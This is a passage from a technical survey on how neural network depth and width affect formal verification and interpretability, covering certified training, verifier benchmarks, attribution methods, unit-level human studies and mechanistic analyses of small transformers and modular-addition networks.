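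Bounds can be very loose even for a network with one hidden layer. Salman and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, allowing every pixel to change by up to a tenth of its full range. The best linear bounds could not rule out errors on 60% of the test images. A mixed-integer solver, which can treat each ReLU as exactly on or off, narrowed the true figure to between 14% and 31%. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the linear figure was 62% and the solver's range was 16% to 34%. The shallow network was hardly easier to verify, but it also had more than twice as many neurons.

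Another weakness of these studies is that they generally compare only one trained network of each shape. Two networks of the same shape, trained from different starting weights, can have different numbers of unstable neurons and take different amounts of time to verify. Testing more images doesn't remove this variation. To isolate the effect of shape, researchers would need to train several networks of each shape from different starting weights, then compare the differences between shapes with the differences within each shape. The results from 2018 to 2020 also come from solvers that newer ones have outperformed, so they are better evidence that the ranking of shapes can vary than that one shape is easier to verify overall.

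### Training a network to be verified

How a network was trained can matter more for verification than its shape. Salman and colleagues also trained the network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons by a method that minimizes an upper bound on its worst-case error. The mixed-integer solver then found the exact error rate, 14.45%, within its limit of an hour per image. For the adversarially trained network of the same shape, it only narrowed the error rate to a range of 18 percentage points. The best linear bound on the error was 62% for the adversarially trained network and 17% for the one trained by the new method.

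This approach is called certified training. In its simplest form, the training program computes interval bounds for each example, assumes the worst output they allow, and adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error. This continues until the bounds are tight enough to be useful. Yet training with loose interval bounds usually gives better results than training with tighter ones. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the harder optimization problem that tighter bounds create.

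Tight interval bounds restrict what a network can compute. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the bounds are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output push that output in the same direction. If the network has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, an engineer can freely choose whether the input raises or lowers the output for only 19 of the 100 input-output pairs, and those choices determine the other 81.

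Mao and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network of four layers, including the output layer. Each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the classification.

| Training method | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
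|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R (intervals as a mild penalty) | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR (intervals on a smaller range) | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Full interval training | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Full interval training made the bounds about 800 times tighter than adversarial training, but it lost 18 points of ordinary accuracy. IBP-R achieved the highest certified accuracy even though its interval bounds were still 30 times too wide, because the final check used a more precise method than intervals. A developer can therefore do without nearly exact interval bounds if a stronger verifier can handle the network. When pixels could change by up to 8 steps, however, SABR and full interval training had higher certified accuracy than IBP-R, at about 31% against 28%. The accuracies for IBP-R come from an earlier paper.

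Interval training also favors width over depth. Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers, again counting the output layer. The share of training images that interval bounds could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose. They interpret this to mean that training had to restrict the deepest networks' weights so heavily to control the bounds that accuracy suffered.

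Making a seven-layer network wider, by contrast, kept improving the result on training images, though by less each time. On test images, doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy from 62.8% to 63.3% for changes of up to 2 steps. With full interval training and changes of up to 8 steps, certified accuracy fell from 34.2% to 34.0%, although Mao and colleagues write that extra width helped in all settings. Wider networks also have more parameters, so a developer who widens a network to make verification easier gives up some compactness.

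A narrow layer loosens interval bounds. If images vary in only k independent ways, a layer of k neurons can carry all the information in them. But the permitted changes to an image include ones outside those k ways, and the interval bounds around an image reconstructed from the layer grow in proportion to k. A layer as wide as the image can copy each pixel, which leaves the bounds unchanged.

Developers can also simplify a network during or after training. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, and quantization stores weights with fewer digits. Kuper and colleagues suggested that both should make verification easier. They gave evidence that pruned and quantized networks keep their accuracy while using less memory, but not that solvers handle them faster. They expected the same benefit from low-precision networks, the most extreme of which are binarized networks. These changes may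 reduce the number of calculations or the work in each, but they do not remove the worst-case hardness of verification.

### Current verifiers and tests with known answers

Verification programs have improved greatly since these early comparisons. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that modern programs can handle networks with millions of parameters. Many still work by bounding and splitting, but with better bounds and better choices of which neuron to split.

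The main public test is VNN-COMP, an annual competition held for the sixth time in 2025. Verifiers attempt the same problems, but nobody knows the correct answers to most of them in advance. According to Troxell and colleagues, the organizers use a majority vote when numerical tolerance issues lead verifiers to disagree. If no verifier finds a valid counterexample, the organizers treat the network as robust, even if no verifier has proved that it is.

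Troxell and colleagues instead built 225 problems whose robustness they could prove mathematically, without using any of the verifiers being tested. They ran five leading verifiers on them, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems of three kinds each verifier solved. A dash means the verifier could not process that kind of network.

| Verifier | Deep contractive | Single-layer convex | Paired neurons |
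|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 of 50 | 19 of 22 | 13 of 14 |
| PyRAT | 50 of 50 | 19 of 22 | 14 of 14 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 of 50 | 19 of 22 | 6 of 14 |
| Marabou | 50 of 50 | 12 of 22 | 2 of 14 |
| nnenum | 50 of 50 | – | – |

In the deep contractive networks, each convolutional block shrinks any difference between two inputs by at least a fixed factor. If every block reduces differences to at most 90% of their size, twenty blocks reduce them to at most about 12%. Adding blocks therefore makes the output less sensitive to changes in the input, the opposite of what happens in the zigzag. All five verifiers solved all 50 problems, with average times ranging from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT.

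The convex networks were harder to verify, although their formula needs only one hidden layer. They are sums of ReLUs with nonnegative coefficients, so they are convex. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so evaluating the corners gives a simple proof. The verifiers' usual relaxations do not use this fact, and they are loose here because many of the neurons are close to switching on or off.

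In the third group, every neuron is unstable, but the neurons are paired so that at least one in each pair is always on. A method that bounds each neuron separately must allow for both being off, and may need to split the problem into many cases to rule this out.

In another group of five problems, the first part of the network maps every permitted input to the same point, so the output is constant even if many wide layers follow. The four verifiers that could process these networks solved all five problems, in about 4 to 6 seconds on average.

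These results show that depth alone does not make a network hard for current verifiers, nor does having a single hidden layer make it easy. They do not isolate the effect of depth, because the groups differ in much more than their number of layers. The results also come from hand-designed networks, and Troxell and colleagues acknowledge repeating the tests with only a limited number of random seeds.

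On two older sets of trained networks, the verifiers left many problems unsolved within six minutes. PyRAT solved the most problems for fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with 47 of 90, but only 8 of 30 for convolutional networks. Marabou did best on the convolutional networks, with 20 of 30. The tests ran on ordinary processors, which may have put verifiers designed for graphics processors at a disadvantage.

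Troxell and colleagues also tried to identify why particular problems timed out. Sixteen of the fully connected problems had interval bounds several orders of magnitude looser than the rest of that set, which suggests that loose bounds were the main obstacle. Seven of the convolutional problems had outputs sensitive to more than a thousand input directions, and at most two verifiers solved each of them. An engineer could use these measurements to decide whether to retrain a network for tighter bounds or look for a verifier that splits cases more effectively.

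Knowing the correct answers also made it possible to detect the verifiers' mistakes. When the permitted change was 99.9% of the smallest one that would alter the network's answer, several verifiers wrongly reported that the network was not robust. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to limited numerical precision. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, they found that a bug made one popular verifier certify some of them as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

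## Experiments on inspecting trained networks

Unlike a verification program, a person inspecting a network needs a readable explanation, such as a map of the pixels that mattered to one decision or a description of what a neuron responds to. Researchers have tested such explanations on trained networks, mostly image classifiers, and have measured how well people understand much simpler models. Hardly any of these experiments vary only the network's depth.

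### Explanations that depend on the wiring

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. At x = 0.4, the two-fold zigzag has a slope of −4. This slope is the sum over two routes through the layers in the deep version (2 × 2 − 2 × 4) and over two active neurons in the shallow version (4 − 8). Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, so depth alone cannot make a plain gradient explanation better or worse.

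Many other methods work backwards from the output, each using its own rule to divide the credit at every layer, and can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Suppose a lender's score equals an applicant's income and ignores her savings, and neither amount is negative. One network computes ReLU(income). Another computes ReLU(income + savings) − ReLU(savings). For an income of 3 and savings of 1, both output 3, and both have a gradient of 1 for income and 0 for savings.

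The z⁺ rule, which several of these methods use, passes credit back only through positive contributions, in proportion to their size. In the first network, it assigns all 3 points to income. In the second, it assigns all the credit to the first neuron, which passes 2.25 to income and 0.75 to savings. The applicant would wrongly conclude that her savings helped her, although they made no difference. Both networks have one hidden layer, so depth doesn't cause this error, but a deeper network has more layers at which a rule like this can misdirect the credit.

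### Gradients that look like noise

An exact gradient can still be of little use to a reader if it changes completely between nearby inputs. For example, the ten-fold zigzag has a slope of −1,024 at x = 0.3 and +1,024 at x = 0.301 in all four networks.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that gradients become erratic in deep networks even when nobody has designed the networks to oscillate. Their simplest networks had one input, 200 neurons per hidden layer and random weights. They calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighboring inputs had similar gradients in the network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradient resembled random noise.

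They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers the gradient passes through. A gradient is a sum over the routes through the network on which every neuron is active. They assumed that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs, so the share of the first input's active routes that are also active for the second halves with every layer. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. The formula does not include width, so rearranging the same neurons into more layers should make the gradients less correlated.

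Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline. Networks that use them are called residual networks. With skip connections alone, the correlation falls as (3/4)ᴸ. Developers usually add batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard average and spread, and the correlation then falls only in proportion to 1/√L. If each layer's own contribution is also scaled down to a tenth, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 in a residual network of 100 layers, whereas it is indistinguishable from zero in a plain network of that depth. In untrained convolutional networks given CIFAR-10 photographs, they also found that the gradients' structure quickly disappeared with depth in plain networks but remained visible at 50 layers in residual ones.

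The proofs cover networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. They were studying why deep networks are hard to train and did not test whether the gradients could serve as explanations. They connected the effect to the exponential number of linear regions a deep network can have. Hanin and Rolnick later found that untrained networks have far fewer regions, but the proof of the effect counts active routes and does not depend on the number of regions.

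Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, studied the grainy gradient maps of trained image classifiers. They argue that the grain reflects sharp changes in the function itself, which sometimes depends on individual pixels, rather than an error in the method. To test this, they trained networks whose designs differed only in how much the ReLU's corner was rounded. Sharper corners produced grainier maps on average over ten random starts on each dataset.

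People often smooth a grainy gradient map by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that the result describes a smoother substitute for the network, and they propose a measure of the gap between the two. Their main experiments vary the activation function rather than depth or width. But if the grain comes from the function the network computes, converting the network to an equivalent shallow one doesn't help an auditor, because both have exactly the same map.

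Another way to simplify a gradient is to show only some of its routes. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two inputs and two active routes. Raising the second input raises the output along the first route and lowers it by the same amount along the second, so the gradient for that input is zero. Lim and colleagues prefer to explain the network's decision by the first route alone, because that route agrees with the decision. This explanation is easier to read, but it suggests that the second input helped, when a small change to that input would not affect the output.

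A deep network has far more routes from its first hidden layer to its output than a shallow one with the same number of neurons. Sixty neurons in one hidden layer give 60 routes, two layers of thirty give 900, and twenty layers of three give about 3.5 billion. A program can still calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass, but any explanation that lists routes must leave out nearly all of them. Lim and colleagues varied how many layers and neurons their routes included, but not the depth of the network, so they did not measure how much this omission reduces accuracy as networks get deeper.

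### Rules that ignore the last layers

An explanation of a network's decision should change if someone randomizes the weights of the last layer, since that layer determines the answer. Earlier researchers had found that guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed this check. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested many methods that modify the rules of backpropagation and found that all but one failed.

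The z⁺ rule fails because it mixes the credit without subtracting. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes three quarters of its credit to the neuron directly below it and a quarter to the other. If the explanation of "cat" starts with all its credit on the first neuron, its shares after one layer are 0.75 and 0.25. If "dog" starts on the second, its shares are 0.25 and 0.75. Every further layer halves the difference between the two explanations. After ten layers, the shares are 0.5005 and 0.4995 for "cat" and the reverse for "dog", so the explanations are practically the same.

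Sixt and colleagues proved that a long enough chain of such layers converges to a single pattern under mild conditions. When they applied the z⁺ rule to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, it gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They suggest that few people had noticed because the standard test images contain only one kind of object, so nobody could see that the map would be the same for another kind.

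To measure the loss directly, they replaced the credit at a late layer with random numbers, passed different random draws back through the network, and compared the results by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two results point in exactly the same direction. They ran this on 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, the residual network ResNet-50, and a small network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Most of the modified rules reached at least 0.99. The z⁺ rule exceeded 0.999999 even in the small network, which has only five hidden layers.

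In theory, depth makes this failure worse because each layer mixes the credit further. But the failure was already almost complete with five hidden layers, so an auditor would do better to change the method than to ask for a moderately shallower network. DeepLIFT, the modified method that passed, compares the input with a reference input and lets positive and negative credit affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too, which is good evidence that the missing interaction causes the failure. Gradient methods, and methods that only change the input and watch the output, do not have this problem.

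Some proposed repairs use a different rule for the final layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps respond to changes in those layers, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly the brightness of areas changed, while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the repair did not work. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends such maps only as pictures of the information the network used, rather than as scores for each input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still lists failing this check as a typical fault of modified backward rules.

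These experiments do not settle how depth affects the faithfulness of attributions. The three networks that Sixt and colleagues tested differ in size, training data and design as well as depth, and the more recent work varies the activation function or the method. As with verification times, isolating the effect of depth would require several trained networks of each shape. It would also require checking their attributions against the effects of changing the inputs.

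### Units that match a concept

Some researchers look for individual neurons with a recognizable function. In a convolutional network, a unit is a set of neurons that share the same weights. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested units against about 1,200 concepts, such as "lamp", "leg" and "red", using images in which people had labeled the matching areas. For each unit, they marked the areas where activation was in the unit's top 0.5%. They divided the overlap between these areas and a concept's labeled areas by the total area the two covered. If the result was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for its best-matching concept.

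This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size pass it if they share 8% of their surface. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each label described what its unit responded to. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels.

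"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) counted how many different concepts individual units detected in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and the paper concluded that "Deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability." The ranking doesn't quite follow depth, since VGG-16 has 16 layers and ranked above GoogLeNet, which has 22. The networks also differ in many other ways, including width. ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet-152 has more chances to match a concept.

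Their experiment with width makes the role of depth even less clear. They tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet to 768 units and removed the fully connected hidden layers after it, making the network wider and shallower. The modified network was only half a percentage point less accurate than the original and had many more concept detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. The comparison gives no reason to expect a deeper network to have more readable units than a wider one that performs the same task. All these networks are now old.

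Bau and colleagues also made a same-function comparison, although it did not involve depth. They rotated the outputs of AlexNet's 256 units, so that each new value was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network still computes the same function. After the rotation, however, 80% fewer concepts had a unit that detected them. For example, a lamp detector and a bed detector might be replaced by one unit that responds to either object and another whose value is the lamp response minus the bed response. Whether units are readable therefore depends on how training arranges the network, and no theorem about the function alone can predict it.

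Training choices that leave depth unchanged also affected the number of detectors. Batch normalization reduced the number considerably, perhaps because it lets training rotate a layer's values more freely. Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on objects, probably because recognizing a scene such as a kitchen requires recognizing several objects in it.

### Fewer weights, the same units

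Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, used the same method to test whether pruning a network's weights makes it easier or harder to interpret. Pruning might help by removing unneeded weights that hide a simpler function, or it might hurt if the smaller network has to represent several concepts in each unit.

They removed 20% of ResNet-50's weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, retrained the network, and repeated these steps. Neither prediction came true. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights remained, and both accuracy and the number of concept detectors were about the same as at the start. Both declined with further pruning. This happened in all three networks they trained. When 11% of the weights remained, nearly 80% of the units that had originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept.

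The pruned network had far fewer parameters but just as many layers and units, so the result concerns compactness at a fixed depth. By this measure, compactness neither helps nor hurts interpretability until accuracy drops. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole units or retraining differently might give a different result. The count also ignores connections, where one would expect pruning to help most because it leaves fewer weights to trace between units. Even that benefit is uncertain, because *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, makes its weights more modular but not its computation.

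### What people can predict about a unit

A person may not understand a unit even if it matches a concept on a list. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understand units with more than 1,900 crowd workers. Each worker saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

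Researchers tested about 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Thirty people judged each unit. When the examples were real photographs, people scored about 80% for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Scores were lower for every network when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

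There was no practical difference in scores between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, which has the same number of layers but wider ones, or DenseNet-201, which has about four times as many layers. A unit's position within its network usually didn't predict its score. The exceptions were two networks pretrained on 400 million images with captions, in which later layers were easier to understand than earlier ones.

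The score of 80% overstates how interpretable all the networks are, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the entire image collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, and scores dropped sharply. With synthetic examples, they fell almost to chance. People had learned what kinds of images produced a unit's most extreme responses, but understood little about its ordinary behavior.

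This design treats each unit as if it had one meaning, so it misses features spread over several units, as happens in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons. It also tests units one at a time, so it does not measure how hard a deep network is to follow. A person could score equally well on the units of a five-layer and a fifty-layer network and still find the second much harder to follow, because she would have to work out how each layer uses the one before. The experiment does give good evidence that individual units in larger networks were no easier to understand, at least in networks released by 2023.

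The closest later study is *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which compares human ratings of six newer vision models with their performance on three tasks. It finds no significant correlation, with values for classification of −0.48 and −0.60, depending on the aspect of interpretability. But with only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily miss a real relationship. It does show that equally accurate models can differ in interpretability. DINOv2 and SigLIP matched CLIP's accuracy but scored about 8 points lower on how well people could locate what a feature responds to. Like the 2023 experiment, the study compares finished models rather than varying depth.

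### Longer lists or more definitions

Nobody can run a large network by hand, so experiments on Lipton's simulatability use much smaller models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomized experiments with 3,800 participants. The models behaved identically but differed in their number of input features and in whether people could see inside them.

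Participants who could see inside a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow its advice when the advice was good. People who could see inside a model were also less able to notice and correct a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An auditor looking for mistakes may therefore benefit less from a readable model than expected. The experiments varied the number of inputs people had to consider, not the number of steps between input and output, so they are not direct evidence about depth.

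*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) comes closer to comparing width with depth. Participants used sets of if-then rules that varied in length, in how often conditions were repeated, and in whether recurring combinations of conditions had names. A lender's rules could be written out in full:

- Steady income, clean record and savings: approve
- Steady income, clean record and own home: approve

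Or they could define an intermediate concept first:

- Steady income and clean record: "solid"
- Solid and savings: approve
- Solid and own home: approve

The first version resembles a network with one wide hidden layer, in which every rule refers directly to the inputs. In the second, "solid" resembles a neuron in an earlier layer whose output several later neurons use. The researchers expected people to answer faster when recurring combinations had names.

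An earlier paper on the same question, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found the opposite. In two sets of tasks, people took longer when the explanation named the combinations than when it left them unnamed. Naming them added about as much time as four extra lines of explanation. Each additional concept slowed people down as much as 2.2 extra lines did in one set of tasks and 1.4 in the other. People also rated the versions with unnamed combinations more favorably. Accuracy hardly varied, although it tended to fall as explanations grew longer and possibly rose as they introduced more concepts.

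People read a flat list faster than a layered one when the explanation is short, but this may not hold for long explanations. If these estimates applied to the ten-fold zigzag, ten definitions would take a reader about as long as 26 extra lines, while a list of all its pieces would have 1,024 lines. The example explanation in the 2019 paper has seven lines, three of them definitions, so the experiments did not test the sizes at which a deep network is much more compact than a shallow one.

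The concepts in these experiments were also far easier to use than hidden neurons. Each concept was either true or false and combined a few stated conditions, whereas a neuron in a trained network has no name and outputs a number that may depend on hundreds of other neurons. A fairer test would give people two small networks that compute the same function, one deep and one shallow, and ask them to predict outputs and find planted errors in both.

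## Case studies in reverse-engineering small networks

Some researchers have tried to understand small trained networks completely by working out the algorithm their weights implement. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, repeat the common comparison to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. For the two-fold zigzag network, the recovered algorithm would be "fold the interval, then fold it again". Most networks explained this fully have only one or two layers.

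### Paths through a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to those numbers. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights, called its attention pattern, to that token and the ones before it, then adds up information from them in those proportions. Ordinary transformers alternate attention layers with layers of neurons, called MLP layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) left out the MLP layers to get models simple enough to analyze.

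Once the attention patterns are fixed, an attention-only transformer without layer normalization is linear, so its output is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either passes through one head or skips the layer, which gives (1 + H)ᴸ paths for L layers of H heads each. The count depends heavily on how the heads are arranged. For example, 24 heads give 25 paths in a single layer but 169 when split evenly across two.

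| Layers | Heads per layer | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 25 |
| 2 | 12 | 169 |
| 12 | 2 | 531,441 |

In a one-layer model, a researcher can work out from the weights what each path does. The path that skips every attention head can use only the current token to predict the next one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds rules that involve three tokens. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head may make "mind" more likely to come next.

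These rules also explain some odd mistakes. An attention head stores separately which earlier tokens matter and what those tokens make more likely, so if one head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Even so, nobody could hold the whole one-layer model in mind. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of one head's effects on the next token has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, whose algorithm is clear but too large to grasp all at once. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable but not simulatable.

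The path count can overstate how much a second layer adds to the work of analyzing a model. With two layers of 12 heads, 144 of the 169 paths pass through two heads. Elhage and colleagues measured the combined effect of such paths in a trained two-layer model and found it small, though they suspected that longer paths would matter more in larger models. Ignoring the 144 two-head paths leaves 25, as many as in the one-layer model.

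But the count also leaves out how the model calculates its attention patterns. A head calculates its pattern by comparing the current token's list of numbers with each earlier token's list, and in the second layer both lists include results from the first. With 12 first-layer heads, each list is a sum of 13 parts, so the comparison has 13 × 13 = 169 terms for every second-layer head. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the second layer's main new ability came from these terms.

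### What a second layer adds

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A two-layer transformer can predict "Dursley" as follows:

1. A first-layer head copies each token's predecessor into that token's list, so the list for "Dursley" now also records "Mrs".
2. A second-layer head gives a high weight to tokens whose recorded predecessor matches the present token. Since the present token is "Mrs", most of the weight goes to "Dursley".
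3. The same second-layer head copies "Dursley" into the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer head an induction head. It worked even on random tokens repeated in the same order, so it doesn't rely on statistics about which words usually follow "Mrs". A one-layer model can copy an earlier word only where general statistics make that word plausible.

The induction head's attention pattern shows that the head selects the right token, but not how. Explaining that requires tracing the pattern back to the first layer, which is easy to get wrong even in a toy model. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in their software that had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

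Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer must be far larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. Their proof puts k secret bits in a sequence, with a marker before each bit. One marker is a question mark, and so is the final token, so the correct prediction is the bit after the earlier question mark.

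In a one-layer transformer, a secret bit's contribution to the final token doesn't depend on the marker before it. Each head therefore combines the secret bits' contributions into one summary, which is the same wherever the earlier question mark is. Since the question mark could precede any of the k bits, the summaries must together contain enough information to recover all of them, which takes at least k binary digits.

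Sanford and colleagues define a transformer's size as the number of heads times the length of the list of numbers representing each token times the number of bits per value. A one-layer transformer's size must grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the length of the lists can stay fixed, while the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is about 20 for a million tokens.

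Like the tent map example, this compares deep and shallow networks that compute the same function, but here training finds the deep solution. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in trained models, and Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which two-layer transformers learned the task while one-layer transformers struggled. The deep version's algorithm can also be described in three sentences. But the theorem covers only transformers that are right on every sequence, so a one-layer model that is usually right could be much smaller.

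*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports that a one-layer transformer also can't check whether brackets are properly nested unless its size grows with the length of the text. Layers beyond the second may help less. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough even for induction heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one, a task for which earlier constructions used three.

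### Two algorithms for the same sum

Depth doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. The best-known evidence comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. They describe two algorithms, one of which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle, just as a 12-hour clock has 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°.

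- The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. This requires multiplying the two numbers' coordinates together, which attention can do.
- The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, again 1 o'clock. This requires only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily produce.

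The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 10 and 4 on a 12-hour clock, because their midpoint is the center, which has no direction. A 59-hour clock has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs are still unreliable. The trained network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 33% of the sums right, compared with 91% with three circles.

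A standard one-layer transformer learned the Clock algorithm, while one with constant attention weights, which is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network, learned the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues could tell the algorithms apart because the Pizza algorithm's score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. When they isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

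Changes in width and attention strength made networks switch abruptly between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Some networks learned neither, and others ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to another with the same task and depth, or even to the same design after retraining.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are versions of the same one, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after dividing by 3, 4 and 5 identify any whole number from 0 to 59. In the trained networks, each group of neurons gives higher scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and the correct answer is the one that gets higher scores from all the groups.

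Both descriptions may be accurate, since one is more abstract than the other. The more detailed one has the advantage of showing an auditor which sums are likely to go wrong.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues tested every possible input to establish that the neurons double the angle, without explaining how the neurons do it. Testing all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums is easy, but an inspector learns nothing about the weights from it. The paper goes on to interpret the neurons' combined output as an approximate integral.

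### Checking whether two networks share an algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test for whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first identifying that algorithm. A program makes altered copies of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. It then checks whether a network's internal values resemble those of its own copies more closely than those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, neither should consistently resemble its own copies more closely. The test produces a score from 0 to 1.

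They first tried the test on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The scores averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those and the two that count. They then tested language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on a task that earlier researchers had already analyzed, which was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Scores were high within each of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and averaged only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier finding that the families use different circuits. (A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task.)

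If the test is reliable, an auditor could analyze a small network and apply the explanation to a much larger one. This could save a lot of work, because earlier researchers found that circuits in larger Pythia models have more components even when the algorithm is the same. But similar internal values are only indirect evidence of a shared algorithm, and two Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models to a degree that Sun and Toneva could not explain.

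### Features that share neurons

Depth makes a network compact by letting later layers reuse earlier results. In the two-layer transformer, for example, several induction heads rely on the same first-layer head. Reuse can help someone studying the network, who has to understand the shared part only once.

A network, even a shallow one, can also represent more features than it has neurons through superposition, which gives features overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent five features. The two neurons' values define a point on a plane, and each feature can have its own direction, 72° from the next. A later neuron measures how active a feature is by how far the point lies in that feature's direction. Neighboring directions overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, so activating one feature also affects the readings for the others.

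| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

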